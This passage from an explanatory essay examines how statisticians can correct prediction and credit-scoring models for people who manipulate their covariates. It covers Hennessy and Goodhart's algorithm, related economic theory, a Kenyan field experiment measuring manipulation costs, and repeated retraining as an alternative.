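Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging can also reduce manipulation costs. Suppose two models have slopes of (2, 0) and (0, 2), with absolute quadratic costs and c = 10. Under either model alone, the squared slopes sum to 4, so each person's manipulation cost is 4/20 = 0.2. The averaged model has slopes of (1, 1), whose squares sum to 2, so the cost falls to 0.1. People now manipulate two covariates instead of one, but each shift is half as large and costs a quarter as much.

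In general, if the two models have equal sums of squared slopes, the saving is the sum of the squared differences between their slopes, divided by 4γc, so it is larger when the models disagree more. Hennessy and Goodhart say that the saving is at most one half, which occurs when the models use entirely different covariates, as often happens with Lasso when few covariates matter. They overlook slopes of opposite sign, which can make the saving larger. For example, models with slopes of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) average to (0.5, 0.5), which cuts spending by 90%. This can happen when two covariates are closely correlated and it is unclear from the data which one matters.

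The statistician must average the models first and then correct the average. If the models with slopes of (2, 0) and (0, 2) were corrected separately, each intercept would be lowered by 0.4. But their average has slopes of (1, 1), and people facing those slopes raise their predictions by only 0.2, so averaging the two corrected models would give predictions 0.2 too low for everyone.

### What the correction assumes

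The method requires the manipulation cost, which clean data do not contain. If the statistician in the running example believes c is 20 when it is 10, she lowers the intercept by 0.25, which removes only half the bias. She also needs to know the form of the cost. If she lowers the intercept when costs are relative, she may get the average prediction right, but she will still overrate people with large covariates and underrate people with small ones.

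She could infer the cost of manipulation after publishing a naive model. If both covariates were equally hard to manipulate, a fall in the re-estimated intercept from 5 to 4.5, with unchanged slopes, would suggest absolute costs with c = 10. But she would have to wait for the outcomes, and by then she would have misjudged a cohort.

Hennessy and Goodhart also assume that everyone faces the same manipulation costs. Suppose half the people in the example face c = 10 and the other half cannot manipulate. The average bias is 0.25, and lowering the intercept by that amount leaves the first group's predictions 0.25 too high and the second group's 0.25 too low. No change to the intercept can remove both errors. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that their algorithm could handle such differences, but the statistician still could not tell from a report which group its sender belonged to. Their model also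 treats the cost of manipulating each covariate separately, whereas Björkegren and colleagues allow a change in one behaviour to make another easier or harder to change.

The closed formulas assume a linear model and people who value every extra point of prediction equally. The three steps could work with other models, provided the statistician can calculate a best response for each candidate. That calculation is harder when the response depends on where a person starts. If a lender approves everyone above a published cut-off, an applicant just below it has a strong reason to manipulate, while one far below it may not bother.

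Clean past data may be hard to find in the markets that Hennessy and Goodhart have in mind. Gamba and Hennessy date the use of accounting ratios to predict corporate bankruptcy to 1968, so a lender today would struggle to find firms that never had a reason to improve theirs. Contaminated data may still be useful, because a statistician who knew both the old rule and the costs could work out the old shifts and subtract them, but she would then rely on the cost estimates twice.

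Finally, the algorithm adjusts the covariates but not the outcomes, which is right only if manipulating a covariate has no effect on the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues make the same assumption and give the counterexample of a student who "games" a test by studying, and so learns the material. In the running example, if manipulating a covariate raised the outcome as much as a true difference of the same size, the naive prediction of 15.5 would be correct and the corrected prediction of 15 would be too low.

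## What other research shows about the argument

Most of the research that bears on Hennessy and Goodhart's assumptions came before their article or doesn't cite it. Two economics papers cite it without disputing its results. Gamba and Hennessy extend its analysis to loans, though they name Frankel and Kartik as the larger influence. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a revision of their 2020 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight briefly mention Hennessy and Goodhart's article among theoretical work on the problem.

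### When some people manipulate more easily than others

When only half the people can manipulate, lowering the intercept cannot correct everyone's prediction, and the remaining error can be large. Suppose a statistician has one covariate, with a variance of 1 and a slope of 2 on clean data. The ability to manipulate is unrelated to the covariate, and those who have it face an absolute quadratic cost with c = 1. If she publishes the slope of 2, they raise their predictions by 4, so even with the best intercept every prediction is wrong by 2. Her mean squared error is then 4, leaving aside random noise in the outcomes. She would get the same error if she ignored the covariate and predicted the average outcome for everyone.

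A flatter model does better because it gives people less reason to manipulate. The table assumes she sets the intercept so that predictions are right on average.

| Published slope | Error from manipulation | Error from the flatter slope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.000 | 0 | 4.000 |
| 1.365 | 0.868 | 0.403 | 1.271 |
| 1.18 | 0.485 | 0.672 | 1.157 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.000 | 4.000 |

No slope brings the error to zero, because a high report may reflect either a high true value or easy manipulation. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call such information "muddled".

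The slope of 1.365 is the fixed point, so if she published it and refitted the model to people's responses, she would get the same slope. The best slope is lower, at about 1.18. Frankel and Kartik make this comparison in general terms in *Improving Information* and conclude that the designer should use a flatter slope than the fixed point. She would have to commit to that slope. If she published 1.18 and then refitted the model to the responses, she would get 1.48, and she would be tempted to use it because it predicts better on the data she has. But people would then respond to the steeper slope, and the improvement would disappear.

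A search engine or a government may be able to resist this temptation. Frankel and Kartik contrast these cases with credit and college admissions, where competition pushes everyone towards whatever predicts best after the fact. A single lender that deliberately underused a credit score would presumably lose good borrowers to rivals that used it fully, so the flatter model might require regulation or collusion in such markets.

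Hennessy and Goodhart's three-step algorithm can find the best slope, although their formula for absolute costs cannot. If the statistician knows that half the population has c = 1, she can compute each past person's report under each possible cost and average the errors, and the algorithm will select a slope of 1.18. She needs to know how costs vary across the population, but not each person's cost.

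Ian Ball extended the muddled-information framework to several covariates. Björkegren and colleagues note that he also examined how the problem depends on the designer's ability to commit.

The loss also depends on the assumption that ease of manipulation is unrelated to the outcome. If the borrowers a lender wants can shift a covariate most easily, a large shift is evidence of a good borrower. Björkegren and colleagues give a simulated example in which manipulation improves even a naive model's predictions. In that case the lender may want to put more weight on the covariate.

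### Credit scores and all-or-nothing manipulation

In the example above, refitting always gives a slope below 2, but Gamba and Hennessy find that refitted slopes can also rise. In their credit model, borrowers with low covariates manipulate most, so reports bunch together, and a one-unit difference between two reports reflects a larger difference in true values. The refitted slope is therefore steeper, while the intercept falls to offset the general inflation of reports. With quadratic costs, the refitted slope exceeded the clean one at every positive value they tried.

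A lender watching for a weakening slope as the sign of Goodhart's law would miss this case entirely, because only the intercept falls.

Their calculations also suggest that refitting can recover most of the accuracy lost to manipulation. With default coded as 0 and repayment as 1, manipulation raised the mean squared error of a refitted linear model by at most about 0.00004. That figure depends on the parameters they chose, and in the quadratic case they gave every borrower the same manipulation cost.

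Gamba and Hennessy also study borrowers who can either raise the covariate by a fixed amount or leave it alone, at a private cost that varies from person to person. Predictions become less accurate because some borrowers manipulate and others don't. If everyone manipulates, the lender can recover all the lost accuracy by lowering the intercept. They find that a lender who commits first should flatten the slope when the covariate is a weak predictor, so that few borrowers manipulate. When it is a strong predictor, she should publish a slope steeper than the one that fits unmanipulated data, so that nearly all of them do.

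A simplified version, in which every point of prediction is worth the same to everyone, shows why. Suppose people can add one unit to a covariate with a variance of 1, at a cost spread evenly between 0 and 2. They manipulate if the published slope exceeds their cost. With a slope of 1.8, 90% do, and the remaining 10% account for most of the mean squared error of 0.29. If the lender raises the slope to 2, everyone manipulates and the error falls to 0.04, all of it because the slope is slightly too steep. But average spending on manipulation rises from 0.81 to 1.00 per person. Hennessy and Goodhart's social planner wanted a flatter model than the statistician did, and would object even more strongly to this steeper one.

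The result reverses Frankel and Kartik's advice, but it depends on manipulation having a fixed size. With quadratic costs, Gamba and Hennessy found that the committed lender's best model was almost identical to the fixed-point model. So a lender needs to know what kind of manipulation is available before she can tell whether to steepen the slope, flatten it or just refit the model. Their paper contains no loan data that could show which case is typical.

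### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

In a field experiment reported in 2020, Björkegren and colleagues tried to measure the manipulation costs that Hennessy and Goodhart take as known. Working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. The app imitated the ones Kenyan lenders use to turn phone records into credit scores. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so participants received cash.

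In some weeks participants earned a flat payment whatever they did, which produced data free of manipulation. In other weeks the app offered randomly chosen rewards for a particular behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The researchers measured how far people shifted each behaviour for a given reward, and used this to estimate how hard it was to manipulate. Their estimates imply that a reward of one US cent per action would produce about 29 extra outgoing texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and one extra incoming call. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

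Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like high earners, or like members of some other group. Some participants saw the exact formula. The standard Lasso model for income paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The version that accounted for manipulation cut the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on outgoing texts by 73%, because texts were so easy to change.

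Across three prediction targets, disclosing the formula raised the standard models' typical error by 23%, from $4.00 to $4.93. The adjusted models had an error of $4.31 when disclosed, about 8% above that of the standard models when kept secret. In the 2025 version, this gap is 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that estimated costs can improve predictions about people who are responding to a model, but weaker evidence about any particular score. The disclosed income models were tested on only 91 and 74 person-weeks, and the three-covariate Lasso model explained less than 2% of the variation in income even on clean data, compared with 62% for overall phone activity. The adjusted models also had a slightly lower error when the formula was secret, so some of their advantage may have come from smaller slopes rather than from a correct account of manipulation.

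Few lenders could run such an experiment for every variable, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports the results in an online appendix. According to the survey answers, outgoing calls were only 1.4 times as hard to manipulate as outgoing texts, compared with 14 times in the experiment. The survey estimates still looked useful for predicting income. With the formula disclosed, the researchers expected an error of $3.88 from the standard model, $3.64 from a model using the survey estimates and $3.59 from one using the experimental estimates. The survey estimates did not improve predictions of intelligence. The researchers calculated these results from their estimated model of behaviour and did not deploy the survey-based rules.

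One of the American Economic Association's journals appears to have accepted the paper, since the association hosts its appendix. In the 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues say they know of no other work that has estimated such a model, deployed it and tested it against real manipulation. They also extend the method to cases where a scoring rule is already in use and nobody has clean data. The decision-maker must then vary the rule at random and use people's responses to estimate both how hard it is to manipulate the rule and how people would behave naturally.

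Rough cost estimates may be more dangerous when decisions are yes or no. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in the assumed cost can leave a classifier with trivial accuracy in the worst case. With Hennessy and Goodhart's linear predictions, a small error in c leaves only a small part of the bias uncorrected, but with a cut-off, the same error can misclassify a whole group of people. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the model with the best worst-case performance over a range of plausible costs.

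### Retraining as an alternative

A statistician who does not know the costs could publish a model, wait for the outcomes, refit it to the new data and repeat. In the running example with relative costs, this works well. The clean slope is 2 and c = 10, so people inflate their reports by 20% and the refitted slope is 2/1.2 = 1.667. Once that is published, people inflate by 16.7% and the next slope is 2/1.167 = 1.714. Further rounds give 1.707 and then 1.708, which is the slope Hennessy and Goodhart's formula gives at once. Refitting and the formula agree because everybody inflates by the same percentage, so the reports still contain all the information in the true values. With equal absolute costs, a single refit is enough.

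When there are two solutions, retraining can reach the sensible one. In the earlier example of a lender penalising debt, a clean slope of −1.6 had manipulation-proof versions at −2 and −8. Retraining from −1.6 gives −1.90, then −1.98, and settles at −2. But if the clean slope is −3, which no manipulation-proof model can match, the successive published slopes are −4.3, −5.3, −6.3, −8.1 and −16. Firms hide more debt each time, and the lender reacts by penalising more heavily the debt they still report. The structural algorithm would have stopped at −5.

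When people differ in how easily they manipulate, retraining at best finds the fixed point, which is usually worse than the best committed model, and it may not get there at all. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a population in which some people manipulated ten times as easily as others, with three covariates. A naive regression had a squared loss of 0.27 on clean data and 3,961 once people responded. Refitting on data from all past rounds reduced the loss to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4. It was 2.11 after 100 rounds and 1.96 after 1,000, compared with 1.94 for the structural model.

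Most of that improvement came in the first three rounds, so it owes more to how badly the first two models performed than to the thousand rounds of retraining. The researchers chose the example to show how badly standard methods can fail, and they gave the structural model the true costs. When they instead doubled the costs and ignored the links between covariates, the structural model's loss was 10.8. Two rounds of retraining then reduced it to 2.5. A crude structural model followed by retraining therefore avoided the worst errors without accurate costs.

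The choice of data matters too. When Björkegren and colleagues refitted the model using only the latest round, its weight on the easiest covariate to manipulate swung between heavy and light. In a similar simulation in the 2025 version of the paper, the swings continued even after a thousand rounds, with losses of 8,401 in one round and 1,101 in the next, compared with 6.9 for the structural model.

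The wait for outcomes may be a bigger obstacle than convergence. An app that predicts phone use can refit its model weekly, but a lender making five-year loans may wait years to learn which borrowers default.

### Learned models under new policies

More flexible models still need data from the new policy regime. The networks in Xu's benchmark of simulated economies, published in July 2026, included a transformer, the type of model behind large language models. In one economy, the government raised its average spending by a quarter and made changes in spending last longer. Networks trained on data from the old policy predicted the next period badly, and the transformer's error of 2.91 was about four times that of a simple linear model. Training on the same amount of data, but with other spending policies included, cut the transformer's error to 0.30 and the linear model's to 0.02.

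The extra data helped much less when the new policy kept the economy close to the conditions in the networks' original training data. This happened when a central bank responded twice as strongly to inflation, which made the economy steadier. The transformer's error was already low, at 0.19, and the extra data reduced it to 0.14. In a model of the euro area with 230 variables, the extra data increased the transformer's error under a new monetary policy from 0.16 to 0.25, apparently because the network was too small to learn from the wider range of data.

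Hennessy and Goodhart's algorithm uses the same remedy on a small scale. Because Xu's extra data and test cases come from the same structural model, the benchmark does not test what happens when that model's economics is wrong. Xu warns that data from a mistaken model could be "confidently wrong". One result hints at this danger, since a simplified, linear version of the correct structural model predicted the effects of extreme shocks less accurately than a basic neural network, with an error of 0.80 compared with the network's 0.37.

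The benchmark also does not show that economic structure is essential. The extra training data covered the range of policies in the test, and Xu did not compare it with equally varied data from a non-structural source.

The steadier economies fit an older argument for using reduced-form models. In *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha accepted the logic of the Lucas critique but argued that it need not matter much for every policy change. If a central bank moves interest rates much as it has in the past, people have little reason to think the policy regime has changed. Their expectations stay roughly the same, so a statistical model estimated on past data can still give a useful forecast. The critique matters when an action is so large or persistent that people revise their view of how policy works.

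The same reasoning helps distinguish introducing a scoring model from adjusting it later. With absolute costs and c = 10, publishing a slope of 2 for the first time creates a bias of 0.40 that the lender cannot detect from clean data. If she then refits the intercept and later raises the slope to 2.1, the bias becomes 0.441, so her old correction is off by only 0.041. She could reasonably make that change without a structural model, provided nothing else changes. If she also began using the score to set much larger loans, people would have far more to gain from each point, and her past data would again be a poor guide to how much they manipulate.
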